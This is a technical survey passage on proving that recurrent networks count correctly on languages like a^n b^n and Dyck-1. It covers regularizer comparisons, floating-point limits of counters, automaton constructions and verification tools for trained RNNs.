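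### What L1, L2 and MDL prefer

Lan and colleagues argue that none of the 3,360 runs found a correct network because of the training objective, rather than bad luck or too short a search. El-Naggar and colleagues had made the same argument for the one-unit ReLU network, where exact conditions on the weights are known. Lan and colleagues have no such conditions for the LSTM, so their evidence is mostly empirical.

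They changed the hand-built network's weights along two random directions in weight space, with 51 steps along each, to make a grid of 2,601 networks. For each objective, they found the network in the grid with the lowest training loss and tested it for n up to 1,500. They then did the same around the best trained network. The table shows results for the weakest and strongest penalties they tried, with accuracies in percent.

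| Objective | Lowest loss near hand-built network | Accuracy there | Lowest loss near trained network | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 0.358 | 100 | 0.358 | 77.3 |
| with L1, strength 0.1 | 250 | 100 | 16.7 | 77.2 |
| with L1, strength 1 | 2,480 | 0 | 163 | 0.1 |
| with L2, strength 0.1 | 37,200 | 99.87 | 42.3 | 77.2 |
| with L2, strength 1 | 372,000 | 99.87 | 420 | 70.4 |
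| MDL | 3,920 | 100 | 5,880 | 78.0 |

Cross-entropy alone does not distinguish the two networks, because they do not differ much on any string in the training data. Another trained network, the best of those without early stopping or regularization, had a cross-entropy of 0.357, lower than the hand-built network's, but its accuracy was only 65 percent. It had apparently fitted chance patterns in the sample.

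L1 and L2 strongly favour the trained network. MDL favours the hand-built one, mainly because its weights have a shorter description, since the cross-entropies are almost equal. MDL was also the only objective for which the hand-built network was the lowest point on its grid in the paper's plots.

The 99.87 percent in the L2 rows is exactly the score of a network that predicts b forever. The L2 penalty may therefore have led to a network that is close to the correct one but no longer recognizes where a string ends.

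Part of the difference between the penalties comes from how Lan and colleagues built the network. Almost all of its L2 penalty comes from the constant 127, whose square is 16,129, and a smaller constant would still nearly saturate the gates. But a smaller constant would not reverse the ranking, because the squared weights of the output layer alone add up to about 1,100, compared with about 420 for all the squared weights of a network near the trained one. The L1 result also depends on the strength of the penalty. At the weakest setting, the lowest point near the hand-built network still had a perfect test score.

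Lan and colleagues state several limits. The plots show only a small part of the space, so a correct network elsewhere could be the best under L1 or L2, although they think this unlikely. A wrong network could also have a better MDL score than the hand-built one. They considered this unlikely too, but it later happened for another language, Dyck-2, in Abudy and colleagues' experiment, described earlier. They think it more likely that some other correct network has a better MDL score, since they did not try to make theirs as short as possible. The MDL objective also changes in jumps, so gradient descent cannot minimize it.

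### How rarely the trained network fails

The trained network fails on infinitely many strings, but almost none of them would ever occur in data like its training data. The grammar produces a^n b^n with probability 0.3 × 0.7^n. The probability that n is 73 or more is therefore

0.7^73 ≈ 5 × 10^-12.

Only about one random string in 2 × 10^11 has this length, so a test on a billion random strings would miss the fault more than 99% of the time.

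A better test for this language is to check every short string once and assume the network gets every longer one wrong. If a network is right for every n up to N, its error rate over the infinite language is at most 0.7^(N+1), because it can only make errors on longer strings. This bound is certain, unlike the 3/N rule for random tests, which holds with 95 percent confidence.

| Every n checked up to | Strings checked | Error rate at most | Random tests for the same bound at 95% confidence |
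|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 13 | 1 percent | about 310 |
| 38 | 39 | 1 in a million | about 3.3 million |
| 72 | 73 | 5 in a trillion | about 600 billion |

So 73 short tests are enough to show that the trained network is right on at least 99.9999999995 percent of strings, weighted by their probability. Its deterministic accuracy depends just as much on the weighting. That accuracy was 77.3 percent when every n up to 1,500 counted equally, but it is at least 99.99999998 percent over the infinite language weighted by probability, even if every prediction on strings with n of 73 or more is wrong.

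A similar bound holds for cross-entropy. The hidden values of an LSTM lie between −1 and 1, so its outputs are bounded and the loss on a single symbol can't exceed some finite number B. The strings from n = 73 on have 2n + 1 predictions each, and together they add at most about 7.5 × 10^-10 × B to the average loss per string. The bound does not hold for an evolved network that can give a legal symbol a probability of 0, because one such mistake makes the average loss infinite.

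The method is fast here because a^n b^n has only one string for each n. Dyck-1 has about 4.9 trillion strings of 50 symbols, so checking all of them would take far longer.

The proof for the hand-built network goes beyond this certificate only by covering the rare long strings, so the two networks are practically interchangeable on strings drawn from the training grammar. But the certificate depends on that grammar. If each string continued with another a with probability 0.99 instead of 0.7, n would be 73 or more in 48 percent of strings, and the trained network could be wrong on nearly half of all strings. Restoring the bound of one in a million would require checking up to n = 1,374, and the trained network would fail this check. The hand-built network needs no new check, whatever the distribution. The difference also matters if someone chooses the inputs deliberately, since the illegal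 string with 73 a's and 72 b's is easy to write down.

### The record of length tests

Earlier tests of trained LSTMs on long strings had very different results, and Lan and colleagues collected several of these tests in 2023. In the oldest of them, from 2001, Gers and Schmidhuber trained a network on 16,000 strings of a^n b^n with n up to 30, and it met their criterion up to n = 1,000. For a^n b^n c^n, they trained with n up to 40, and the network met the criterion up to n = 500.

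Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM with ten memory cells on a^n b^n with n up to 100. It classified strings correctly up to n = 256. Beyond that, it began to reject legal strings and to accept strings with one b too many, because its gates were not fully saturated and it subtracted slightly less for each b than it added for each a. The counter was plainly visible in its memory even on a string with n = 1,000, which the network got wrong. It had scored 100 percent on a test of 1,000 random strings in which the numbers of a's and b's differed by at most four, but the test only covered n up to about 200, which was too short to reach the first failure.

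The LSTM trained on a^n b^n c^n with n up to 50 was correct until n = 100, then began to accept strings with an extra b. The random test for this language used n up to about 150, so it included lengths past the point of failure, and the LSTM scored 98.6 percent.

In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, the longest test strings were even closer to the training range. The researchers trained LSTMs with three hidden units on balanced brackets of up to 50 symbols and tested them on 5,000 strings of 52 to 100 symbols. Nine of ten networks made no errors, and the other got one string wrong. The researchers concluded that LSTMs "can indeed perform unbounded dynamic counting", but the tests support this only for strings of up to 100 symbols. El-Naggar and colleagues later trained very small LSTMs on the same kind of data, and all of them failed at 1,000 symbols.

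The same study interleaved several kinds of brackets, each of which had to balance separately. With six kinds, the median score on the longer strings was 98.1 percent. In plots of one network with eight memory cells, six cells closely followed the six bracket depths. Such plots are good evidence that a network has a counting mechanism, but they cannot show whether the counting steps are exactly equal. The LSTM of Weiss and colleagues also had a clear counter.

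We can't rank the networks by these numbers, because their tasks differed. Gers and Schmidhuber showed their networks every symbol that could come next, which gives more information than showing only the one that does. Weiss and colleagues used strings labelled as legal or illegal. The studies also used different amounts of data and different criteria for success.

Lan and colleagues therefore proposed a common benchmark with a single score, b. A network trains on 1,000/b strings and must then be right on the next 1,000 × b strings in order of length. A score of 10 means that 100 training strings were enough for the next 10,000. On a^n b^n, the LSTM reached this score only with the 0.5 percent tolerance mentioned earlier. Without it, the LSTM scored less than 1, which means that even after 1,000 training strings it made at least one mistake in the next 1,000. On the other five languages,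 the LSTM scored less than 1 even with the tolerance. An LSTM with an added stack did better on three of them, but only when small errors were allowed.

Networks trained with MDL had the highest score without tolerance on three languages: 10 for a^n b^n, 4 for a^n b^m c^(n+m) and 2 for Dyck-1. They scored less than 1 on the other three.

The benchmark is a weaker test of performance on long strings when a language has many strings of each length. To score 2 on Dyck-1, a network trained on 500 strings must get 2,000 test strings right. In the group's earlier training set of that size, the longest string had 16 symbols. After training on such a set, the 2,000 test strings would all have 18 symbols or fewer, because there are 4,862 balanced strings of 18 symbols. According to the paper, no score from a finite test can identify a network that is right for every string, and the alternative is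 an analytical proof.

Gradient descent can at least come very close to a correct counter. The two best LSTMs of Fun and colleagues, described at the beginning, passed tests at about ten thousand times their training length, although nobody has proved them correct. They had already passed these tests when Lan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no network trained by gradient descent that did well on strings orders of magnitude longer than its training strings.

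### Later work on MDL as a regularizer

The 2024 plots covered only two random directions around one network. The searches by Abudy and colleagues described earlier started from correct networks and allowed changes in any direction. In *Minimum Description Length for Regularization and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Abudy (2025) reasons that nobody can score every possible network to find the one that scores best under an objective, but a good objective should at least keep a correct network or replace it with a better one.

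Two of the six tasks go beyond counting and brackets: a small grammar of arithmetic expressions and a toy version of English. The researchers ran separate experiments with a genetic search over whole architectures, a genetic search for the weights, and gradient descent. Abudy concludes that L1, L2 and training without regularization push networks away from correct solutions, while MDL favours correct solutions over approximations regardless of the search algorithm.

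The numbers given earlier mostly support this, apart from L1's good result on a^n b^n and MDL's failure on Dyck-2. The experiments also provide little evidence about whether training could find a correct network, since every search began with one.

A differentiable objective might help, because gradient descent could minimize it directly. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) defines a class of objectives whose minimizer compresses any dataset as well as possible, up to an additive constant, as the limits on the model's size and other resources increase, and proves that such objectives exist for transformers. A differentiable version favored a simple solution that generalized well, but standard optimizers failed to find that solution from random starting weights.

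*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) challenges the view that penalties on weight size measure simplicity poorly. Its main theorem relates the smallest weight norm a network needs to compute a function to K/log K, where K is the length of the shortest program for that function. An ordinary weight penalty leads to asymptotically optimal compression of the data if its strength grows with the logarithm of the total code length.

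The theorem does not contradict the experiments with small LSTMs. Lan and colleagues compared particular networks under fixed penalty strengths, while the theorem is about the best possible network under a penalty that changes with the data. The theorem also assumes that the complexity K of the best function grows without limit as the training sets change. As more strings from a^n b^n are added, the best function should instead settle on one short rule, so the theorem does not apply.

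## Rounding error: finite-state networks and counters compared

The proof for the hand-built LSTM assumes its gates are exactly open or shut, and the proofs for the evolved counters assume arithmetic without rounding. But a sigmoid gate never quite reaches 0 or 1, and computers round. A network that only has to store one of a fixed number of states can correct these small errors at every step, so a proof for all lengths can also cover the running program. A counter can't correct its errors this way, and on a real machine every counter eventually fails.

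### States that correct their own errors

*Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) showed how to turn any finite-state automaton into a recurrent network that accepts the same strings, whatever their length. The network has one sigmoid unit for each of the automaton's n states, plus an output unit. The unit for the current state should be close to 1 and the other state units close to 0.

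The network is second-order, which means that its weights apply to products of an old unit value and an input:

S_i(t+1) = σ(b_i + Σ W_ijk S_j(t) I_k(t))

The input I_k is 1 if the network is reading symbol k and 0 otherwise, so each symbol in effect has its own set of weights. A single number H, the weight strength, determines all of them:

- If symbol k leads from state j to state i, the weight from unit j to unit i is H.
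- If symbol k leads from state j to a different state, the weight from unit j to itself is −H.
- The weight from unit j to the output unit is H if symbol k leads from state j to an accepting state, and −H if not.
- Every bias is −H/2, and all other weights are 0.

The network accepts a string if the output unit ends above 0.5.

Consider an automaton that accepts strings with an even number of 1s. It has two states, even and odd. A 1 switches between them and a 0 changes nothing. When the network reads a 0, each state unit's value x therefore becomes

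σ(H(x − 1/2)).

With H = 8, a unit that should be at 0 but has reached 0.1 goes to 0.039, 0.024, 0.022 and 0.021 over the next four 0s, and stays at about 0.021. A unit at 0.9 rises in the same way to 0.979. Near these two stable values, each step reduces an error to about a sixth of its size.

Omlin and Giles prove that the function has two stable values if H is above 4. Its slope at x = 1/2 is H/4, and values move away from the middle only if that slope is above 1. With H = 3, the only stable value is 0.5. The unit for "even" then falls from 1 to 0.82 after one 0 and to 0.72 after two, while the unit for "odd" rises to 0.28, and the network wrongly rejects 000.

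### The condition on H

In a larger network, a unit also gets small unwanted signals from other units that are not quite at 0. An induction shows that, if H is large enough, the current state's unit stays at or above 1 − ε and every other state unit stays at or below ε despite these signals, for some small ε.

*Base case.* The network starts with exactly 1 in the unit for the start state and 0 in the others.

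The new current state's unit gets at least H(1 − ε) from the old current state's unit and loses at most Hε through its own negative weight. With the bias, its total input is at least H(1/2 − 2ε).

The units for the other states should be near 0. Each gets at most n small signals, so its input is at most −H(1/2 − nε).

For n of 2 or more, the invariant therefore survives every step if σ(−H(1/2 − nε)) is at most ε. The output unit is then also right, because the unwanted signals add up to less than half of H. A suitable ε exists exactly when H is at least

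H_0(n) = the minimum of ln((1 − ε)/ε) / (1/2 − nε) over ε between 0 and 1/(2n).

Omlin and Giles derive the same threshold for the existence of two stable values in the worst case. Their printed theorem adds two inequalities that the induction above doesn't need. They obtain these inequalities by comparing a unit's weighted input with a threshold for its output.

| States n | Sufficient weight strength H_0(n) |
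|---|---|
| 2 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 16.9 |
| 1,000 | 22.0 |

The parity network with H = 8 is therefore correct on strings of any length, and its state units always stay within 0.028 of 0 or 1.

The proof also tolerates rounding errors. With ten states and H = 13, values within 0.0088 of 0 or 1 are within 0.0047 of 0 or 1 after the next step. So the proof would still hold with an extra error of 0.004 per unit at each step, and single-precision rounding errors are thousands of times smaller. Papazov and colleagues had to assume this kind of guarantee for their probability-based adders.

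Much smaller weights often work in practice. Omlin and Giles built a network from a random 100-state automaton and tested it on 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols each while raising H from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.1. Most of the improvement came between 5 and 6, and the network made no errors above 6.3. The worst case behind the table assumes that every unit gets unwanted signals from all n state units, but in a random automaton only a few states lead to any given state on the same symbol. Omlin and Giles give a weaker condition for such sparse networks. They also report that an H of about 6 was enough for random automata of any size, whereas H has to grow with the automaton if many states lead to the same one. By the 3/N rule, an error-free test on 1,000 strings shows only that the error rate on such strings is below 0.3 percent.

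Further results show that the network stays correct if the weights that the construction leaves at 0 take random values instead, as long as these values are small enough. The tolerance shrinks as the network grows. Omlin and Giles stress that they prove only that correct networks exist and do not claim that training can find them.

Later work found similar stability in other networks. *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy* (2023) uses the two stable values of the sigmoid to build automata into second-order networks with bounded precision. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023) describes automata built into ordinary tanh networks with saturated units. Further training of these networks usually stopped at once, probably because saturated units have almost no gradient, so the researchers had to add noise to the weights to study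 training. By contrast, El-Naggar and colleagues found that training moved one-unit counters away from their correct weights.

Noise during training can even produce stable states. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) describes networks trained with noise added to their recurrent units. The hidden states formed compact clusters, and each symbol always led from a given cluster to the same next one, so a finite automaton could be extracted in every case. In the network for base-4 addition, only one recurrent unit fed back into the recurrent layer, which makes sense because the network only has to remember the carry.

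### Why a counter keeps its errors

A sigmoid unit that stores 0 or 1 can pull 0.1 back towards 0 because the values in between have no meaning. Every whole number is a valid counter value, so correcting errors such as 41.01 for 41 would require infinitely many stable values. The update c + 1 has none, so an error of 0.01 in c remains in c + 1.

Stable units elsewhere in the network don't solve this. Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, extend the analysis of stable values from the sigmoid to tanh, which an LSTM uses to propose changes to its memory. During a long run of a's the proposal settles at one stable value, ξ⁺, and during a long run of b's at another, ξ⁻. With fully open gates, the count after n of each is

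n(ξ⁺ + ξ⁻).

Each proposal is stable, but the count returns to 0 only if the two values are exactly opposite. Any difference between their sizes causes an error in the count that grows in proportion to n.

Stacks can have the same problem. In *A provably stable neural network Turing Machine*, Stogin, Mali and Giles (2020) describe an earlier design that lets a network add or remove a fraction of a symbol. If the network adds 0.98 of a symbol and then removes 0.97, 0.01 remains. After 100 such pairs, the stack holds a whole symbol when it should be empty. One remedy is to round after every operation, as Joulin and Mikolov did with their stack at test time.

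### Where a floating-point counter stops

Rounding also limits a counter whose steps are exactly equal. A single-precision number has 24 significant binary digits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2^24 = 16,777,216. Between 2^24 and 2^25, it can represent only the even ones. The sum 2^24 + 1 lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the standard rule for ties rounds it back to 2^24, so a counter that adds 1 for each a stops increasing at 2^24.

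Subtraction still works, because 2^24 − 1 is representable. After 16,777,217 a's the counter is at 16,777,216, so 16,777,216 b's bring it to 0. The network therefore accepts a string with one a too many. On the legal string with 16,777,217 of each letter, it signals the end one b too early.

| Number format | Significant bits | Counter stalls at |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 256 |
| Half precision | 11 | 2,048 |
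| Single precision | 24 | 16,777,216 |
| Double precision | 53 | 9,007,199,254,740,992 |

At a million symbols per second, a single-precision counter stalls after 17 seconds and a double-precision one after 285 years.

The kind of error depends on the network's design. Weiss and colleagues describe ReLU networks that count the a's in one unit and the b's in another, then check whether the difference is 0. In single precision, both units stop increasing at 2^24 (16,777,216). Such a network would therefore accept any string of a's followed by b's with at least that many of each, even if there are a billion more of one than the other.

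The evolved a^n b^n network of Lan and colleagues has a counter that adds 2 for each a and subtracts 1 at every step. In 32-bit floating point, the value at which the counter stalls depends on the order of these operations. If the addition comes first, a counter at 2^24 − 1 goes to 2^24 + 1, which rounds to 2^24, and the subtraction returns it to 2^24 − 1. If the subtraction comes first, the counter reaches 2^24 and stalls there. Their published code stores input and target sequences as floating-point arrays whose precision is set by a constant named FLOAT_DTYPE. If the whole network runs in 32-bit arithmetic, the theorem fails once n exceeds the stall value. In 64-bit arithmetic, it fails at about 2^53. Their tests reached only about n = 1,000, far too short to show either limit.

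Fractional weights cause a different problem. The counter that Lan and colleagues evolved for a^n b^n c^n counts in thirds, which binary floating-point numbers cannot represent exactly, so a proof for the running program would have to bound the accumulated error. Their Dyck-1 network rounds (2 + o)/3 down, where o is the number of open brackets. When o is 1, the value before rounding should be exactly 1, but a computed value of 0.9999999 would round down to 0, and the network would then forbid the closing bracket. Every nonempty balanced string has exactly one bracket open just before its end, so ordinary tests check this case. The network passed on 50,000 strings, which rules out the fault.

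### The hand-built LSTM in exact arithmetic

For the hand-built LSTM, exact arithmetic creates a problem that floating-point arithmetic removes. The gates that Lan and colleagues hold open with a bias of 127 are then not quite open, because σ(127) falls short of 1 by

δ = e^(−127) ≈ 7 × 10^-56.

The memory loses this fraction of its count at every step. After n a's, the count is slightly below n. The next n steps multiply it by (1 − δ)^n, which removes about n²δ. The losses on the individual additions and subtractions nearly cancel, so the final count is about −n²δ instead of 0.

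The error reaches one unit when n² = 1/δ, at about n = 4 × 10^27. The first wrong prediction comes slightly earlier, near n = 3 × 10^27, when the end marker becomes more likely than the last b. So even without rounding, the network is not correct for every n. A larger bias only postpones the failure, because no finite input brings a sigmoid to exactly 1.

On a computer, σ(127) rounds to exactly 1 in both single and double precision. The leak disappears, but the counter now stalls.

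| Arithmetic | Value of the forget gate | First failure |
|---|---|---|
| Gates taken as exactly 0 or 1, no rounding | 1 | never |
| Exact sigmoid, no rounding | 1 − 7 × 10^-56 | n near 3 × 10^27 |
| Double precision | 1 | n = 2^53 + 1 |
| Single precision | 1 | n = 2^24 + 1 |

Rounding can even make the network count higher. With a constant of 20 instead of 127, the network would fail near n = 17,000 in exact arithmetic. In single precision, σ(20) also rounds to 1, so the same weights would work up to n = 16,777,216.

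### Any fixed number of bits

Better rounding rules or a better way of storing the count could raise these limits but not remove them. If the hidden state occupies B bits, it has at most 2^B possible values. Each input symbol changes the state from one of these values to another, so the network is a possibly enormous finite-state automaton.

A network with B bits of hidden state cannot handle a^n b^n for every n. It has at most 2^B states, so among the strings of 1 to 2^B + 1 a's, at least two must leave it in the same state. Suppose these have i and j a's, with i smaller than j. After i b's, the network is again in the same state for both strings, so it makes the same prediction. But the first string is complete and the second still needs more b's, so the prediction is wrong for one of them.

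This argument gives only an upper limit on how far a network can count. A 32-bit number can take about 4.3 billion values, but a single-precision counter with steps of 1 stops increasing at about 17 million. Dave and colleagues estimate that a simple recurrent network keeping its count within the range of tanh could distinguish at most about 1.5 million values in single precision, and fewer once they allow for practical losses.

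Weiss and colleagues conclude that LSTMs and ReLU networks with finite precision can count without bound, while GRUs and tanh networks are finite-state. But with a fixed number of bits, all four are finite-state. The distinction is still useful because the first two can store a count as an ordinary number that grows, whereas the others have to fit it into a fixed range, which uses up precision quickly. For example, Siegelmann and Sontag's proof that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine stores a whole stack in the digits of one number. Weiss and colleagues estimate that single precision has room for roughly 15 entries in such a stack.

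A theorem about every n is literally false of any program that keeps its count in a fixed number of bits, including ordinary software. A program that counts a's in a 32-bit integer fails on long enough strings, but programmers still say that its algorithm recognizes a^n b^n. They treat the size of the integer as a separate limit, which they can raise without changing the algorithm.

This reply is convincing for the evolved counter, because switching from single to double precision moves its first failure from about 2^24 to about 2^53 without retraining. The best trained LSTM of Lan and colleagues failed at n = 73 because its counting steps were unequal, and higher precision would not make them equal. The idealized theorem correctly distinguishes the two cases.

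It also leads to a theorem about the running program. Floating-point addition of whole numbers is exact as long as the results stay within the limit, so the induction holds up to that point. In single precision, the evolved a^n b^n network is correct for every n up to 16,777,215, whichever operation comes first. The theorem's margin of 10^-6 is large enough to cover the rounding error in the probabilities.

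For brackets, the limit applies to nesting depth, not length. In single precision, the toy bracket counter from the first section is correct on every string that never has more than 16,777,216 brackets open at once. There are infinitely many such strings, so even this statement about the running program covers more cases than any finite test could check.

### Growing memory and trained counters

A network can escape the finite-state limit if its memory grows with the input, even if each number in it has fixed precision. Stogin and colleagues designed such a memory, a stack of vectors with no maximum length. They prove that it stays close to an ideal stack after any number of operations, even if the learned parameters are slightly off. They also show that seven bounded-precision units can simulate any Turing machine by using two of these stacks, joined end to end, as a tape. Chung and Siegelmann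 (2021), in *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks*, use modules that add fixed-precision units when they need more memory and release them afterwards. Their network simulates a universal Turing machine with 54 units plus these modules. These proofs are about networks that researchers designed, and a real machine eventually runs out of memory.

Trained counters are much less reliable, and Dave and colleagues show that an easy test can hide this. They trained LSTMs and second-order networks to tell legal from illegal strings of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on strings of 41 to 500 symbols. They chose the illegal strings in three ways: at random, by limited edits to legal strings, or as near misses such as a^(n−1) b^(n+1) c^n. As a control, they trained only the output layer of an LSTM and left its recurrent weights at their random starting values. The table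 shows average percent accuracy on a^n b^n c^n over ten random seeds.

| Illegal strings | LSTM | Second-order network | LSTM, only output layer trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.3 | 99.3 | 93.1 |
| Edited | 90.2 | 97.3 | 78.6 |
| Near misses | 74.4 | 82.1 | 74.5 |

On near misses, the fully trained LSTMs did no better on average than those with random recurrent weights, although the best of the ten reached 87.5 percent. The control scored 93.1 percent on random illegal strings, so a high score on such strings is little evidence of counting.

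Dave and colleagues partly blame limited precision. An LSTM's output layer receives tanh(c) instead of the count c, and in single precision tanh(c) rounds to exactly 1 once the count reaches 10, so the output layer cannot distinguish 10 from 11. A correct counter doesn't need to, because it only has to separate 0 from everything else. Rounding does harm when a trained counter has drifted so far that a legal string ends at, say, 12 instead of 0. The output layer then receives the same value for a string with one letter too many.

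## Finding proofs for networks trained in the ordinary way

Most of the networks with proofs so far are small enough to read, because people built them by hand or because an evolutionary search favoured few units and simple fractions. Ordinary training favours neither. A two-layer LSTM with 50 hidden units per layer and an alphabet of 28 symbols has about 36,000 weights. The number of possible activation patterns is also a problem. A ReLU unit is either active or cut off at zero, so seven of them have 2^7 = 128 patterns at each step and about 10^211 over 100 steps. Most of these never occur, but a proof has to rule them out.

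Trained weights are also only nearly right, so exact invariants like those in the earlier proofs fail. A proof has to use inequalities that allow some error and that every step preserves. This can work for finite-state networks, which correct their errors, but not for a counter that drifts.

Researchers have therefore used software to search for proofs, and have often accepted a weaker statement than correctness at every length.

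### Replacing the memory with a bound

A feed-forward network has no memory and takes an input of fixed size. Verification tools for such networks can check, for example, whether any input in a given range pushes the output above 16. They either find such an input or prove that none exists. For ReLU networks the problem is NP-complete, and in the worst case the running time grows exponentially with the number of units.

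One way to use these tools on a recurrent network is to unroll it, which means copying it once per time step and connecting each copy's hidden state to the next. The result is an exactly equivalent feed-forward network, but only for that number of steps, and 100 steps need 100 copies.

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, avoid the copies. Their running example is a single ReLU unit with a recurrent weight of 1, like the bracket counter discussed earlier, except that its inputs are real numbers between −3 and 3:

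h_t = max(0, h_(t−1) + x_t)

The question is whether h can reach 16 within five steps. Jacoby and colleagues remove the loop and add two ordinary inputs, the old hidden state m and the time t. The resulting "snapshot network" describes one step at an unspecified time and has only one more unit than the original, however many steps the question covers. Since m could now be any number, they also need a bound on it, here m ≤ 3(t − 1).

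The verification tool then answers two questions about the snapshot network:

- *Is the bound an invariant?* At t = 1 the memory is 0, so the bound holds. If m ≤ 3(t − 1) and x ≤ 3, the new state is at most 3t, which is the bound for the next step.
- *Does the bound imply the property?* With t at most 5, m is at most 12 and the new state at most 15, so h cannot reach 16.

If the tool finds no violation in the snapshot network, there is none in the recurrent network. If it does find one, the recurrent network may still be correct, because the violation may use a value of m that satisfies the bound but never occurs.

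The software has to find the bound itself. No algorithm can find a suitable invariant in every case, so Jacoby and colleagues search only for bounds of the form α(t − 1). For a single unit, they choose α by binary search, raising it if the bound is not an invariant and lowering it if the bound is an invariant but does not imply the property.

When a layer has several units, their bounds depend on each other. In one of the paper's examples, the first unit adds up both old states and an input of at most 3. If the second unit stays at 0, the bound 8(t − 1) works for the first. If the second can grow by 2 per step, the first can reach 10t − 7, which exceeds 8t from step 4 on. (The paper says the bound fails within three steps, but it still holds there.) Jacoby and colleagues therefore use an integer programming solver to search for all the values of α together.

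The method was tested on six networks trained to tell 20 speakers apart by voice. Each had about 220 units, of which only 2 to 8 had memory, followed by five memoryless layers of 32 units each. The tests used 25 random inputs, each repeated unchanged at every step, and asked whether changing the input values by up to 0.01 could make the second-ranked speaker overtake the first. Ruling this out is weaker than proving full robustness, because it ignores the other 18 speakers. Asking this for every network, input and step limit from 2 to 20 gave 2,850 questions.

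The method proved the property in 1,919 cases, or 67 percent, and the other 931 remained open. The median run took 5.4 seconds and the longest 95 minutes. Success depended heavily on the number of memory units:

| Memory units | Proved at 5 steps (of 25) | Proved at 10 steps | Proved at 20 steps | Proved overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100% |
| 2 + 2 in two layers | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100% |
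| 4 | 25 | 14 | 12 | 71% |
| 4 + 2 in two layers | 19 | 16 | 15 | 69% |
| 4 + 4 in two layers | 25 | 8 | 8 | 51% |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 13% |

Jacoby and colleagues attribute the decline over time to the form of the bounds, which widen at every step even though the actual values usually grow little. The method was still far faster than unrolling. On a smaller network, it took 2.5 seconds to resolve a query about 180 steps, while RNSVerify, an earlier tool based on unrolling, had not finished after 24 hours.

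These results hold only up to the stated number of steps. In the running example, the bound h ≤ 3t holds at every step, but the property does not, since six inputs of 3 bring h to 18. In other cases, the bound itself eventually fails. Jacoby and colleagues give an example in which a second unit adds up the values of the first, so it can reach 3 + 6 + … + 3t = 3t(t + 1)/2. The bound 9t is correct up to t = 5, but at t = 6 the unit can reach 63, which exceeds the bound of 54.

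Bounds of this kind also can't express that a network counts correctly. After 100 symbols, a correct bracket counter may hold any even number from 0 to 100, depending on the string. An invariant for counting has to relate the hidden state to the symbols read so far, as the hand-written invariants do, not only to the time step.

### Enclosing the reachable states

An invariant that does not depend on the time step can cover any number of steps. Zhang, Shinn and colleagues looked for such invariants in a network with seven recurrent ReLU units in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis* (2020). They had trained the network on a task from neuroscience in which a person watches moving dots and reports whether they drift left or right on average. The network receives no evidence for 10 steps, then noisy evidence for 50, and then has 50 steps to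 output +1 or −1.

One property they checked was whether the network always makes the right choice if all the evidence lies within a given range on one side of zero. Their method calculates the set of hidden states that the network can reach after each step, which is a union of polytopes (the higher-dimensional counterparts of polygons). Each ReLU can split a polytope in two, because the network transforms the part where the unit is active differently from the part where it outputs zero. The number of polytopes can therefore grow exponentially.

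To stop this growth, the software searches for a polytope P of hidden states from which no allowed input can lead outside P. If a candidate fails, the software enlarges it and tries again until it succeeds or the polytope includes a state that would violate the property. By induction, a successful P proves the property for the rest of that phase. This would hold even if the phase lasted a million steps instead of 50, although the study only concerns runs of 110 steps.

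With a time limit of 100 minutes per question, this method settled 27 of 30 evidence ranges. Simple interval arithmetic was enough for nineteen. Another tool, NNV, settled the remaining three in about half a second each but failed on most of the hard ranges that the invariant method had settled. In three of the 30 ranges, the network did not always choose correctly. A second property, whether one strong contrary signal can reverse a decision, was harder to settle. The invariant method settled 23 of 48 cases and NNV settled 29.

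The calculations use rounded arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues mention a solver precision of 10^-8 and believe the errors are insignificant. This is plausible, but it leaves a small gap in the proof. They also tried a model checker that calculates with exact fractions. It could solve variants of the first property but needed more than 20 hours.

A polytope is bounded, so it can contain all the states of a network that settles into a decision but not those of a counter, whose value can grow without limit. The method suits networks that behave like finite-state machines.

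### Extracting an automaton with queries

If a trained network behaves like a finite-state automaton, one can try to recover the automaton and prove things about that instead. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) does this with L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an unknown automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a particular string belongs to the automaton's language. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct, and must return a counterexample if it is not.

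For a network that accepts strings with an even number of 1s, L* first queries the empty string, 0 and 1. The network accepts the first two and rejects 1, so 1 must lead to a different state from the empty string. L* then queries 10 and 11. The network rejects 10 and accepts 11, so a 0 stays in the new state and a 1 leads back. Every transition now has a destination, and L* proposes a two-state automaton. In larger cases, L* also queries strings with endings added, because two accepted strings may still lead to different states, which shows when adding the same ending to both gives different results.

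Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network. Equivalence queries are hard, since they concern infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues answer them approximately by dividing the network's hidden states into regions and treating each region as one state of a second, rougher automaton. They begin with a single region. The software explores this rough automaton and the one proposed by L* in parallel, and stops when they conflict:

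- If the network's verdict on a string differs from that of the proposed automaton, the string is a counterexample, and L* revises its proposal.
- If one region corresponds to two different states of the proposed automaton, the software finds an ending that separates those states and runs the network on the strings in question. Either this produces a counterexample, or the region was too large and the software splits it.

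Every counterexample is genuine because the network has classified the string. The search can therefore expose errors that tests have missed. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognize simple email addresses until it scored 100 percent on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that the network accepted 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net, none of which contains an @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

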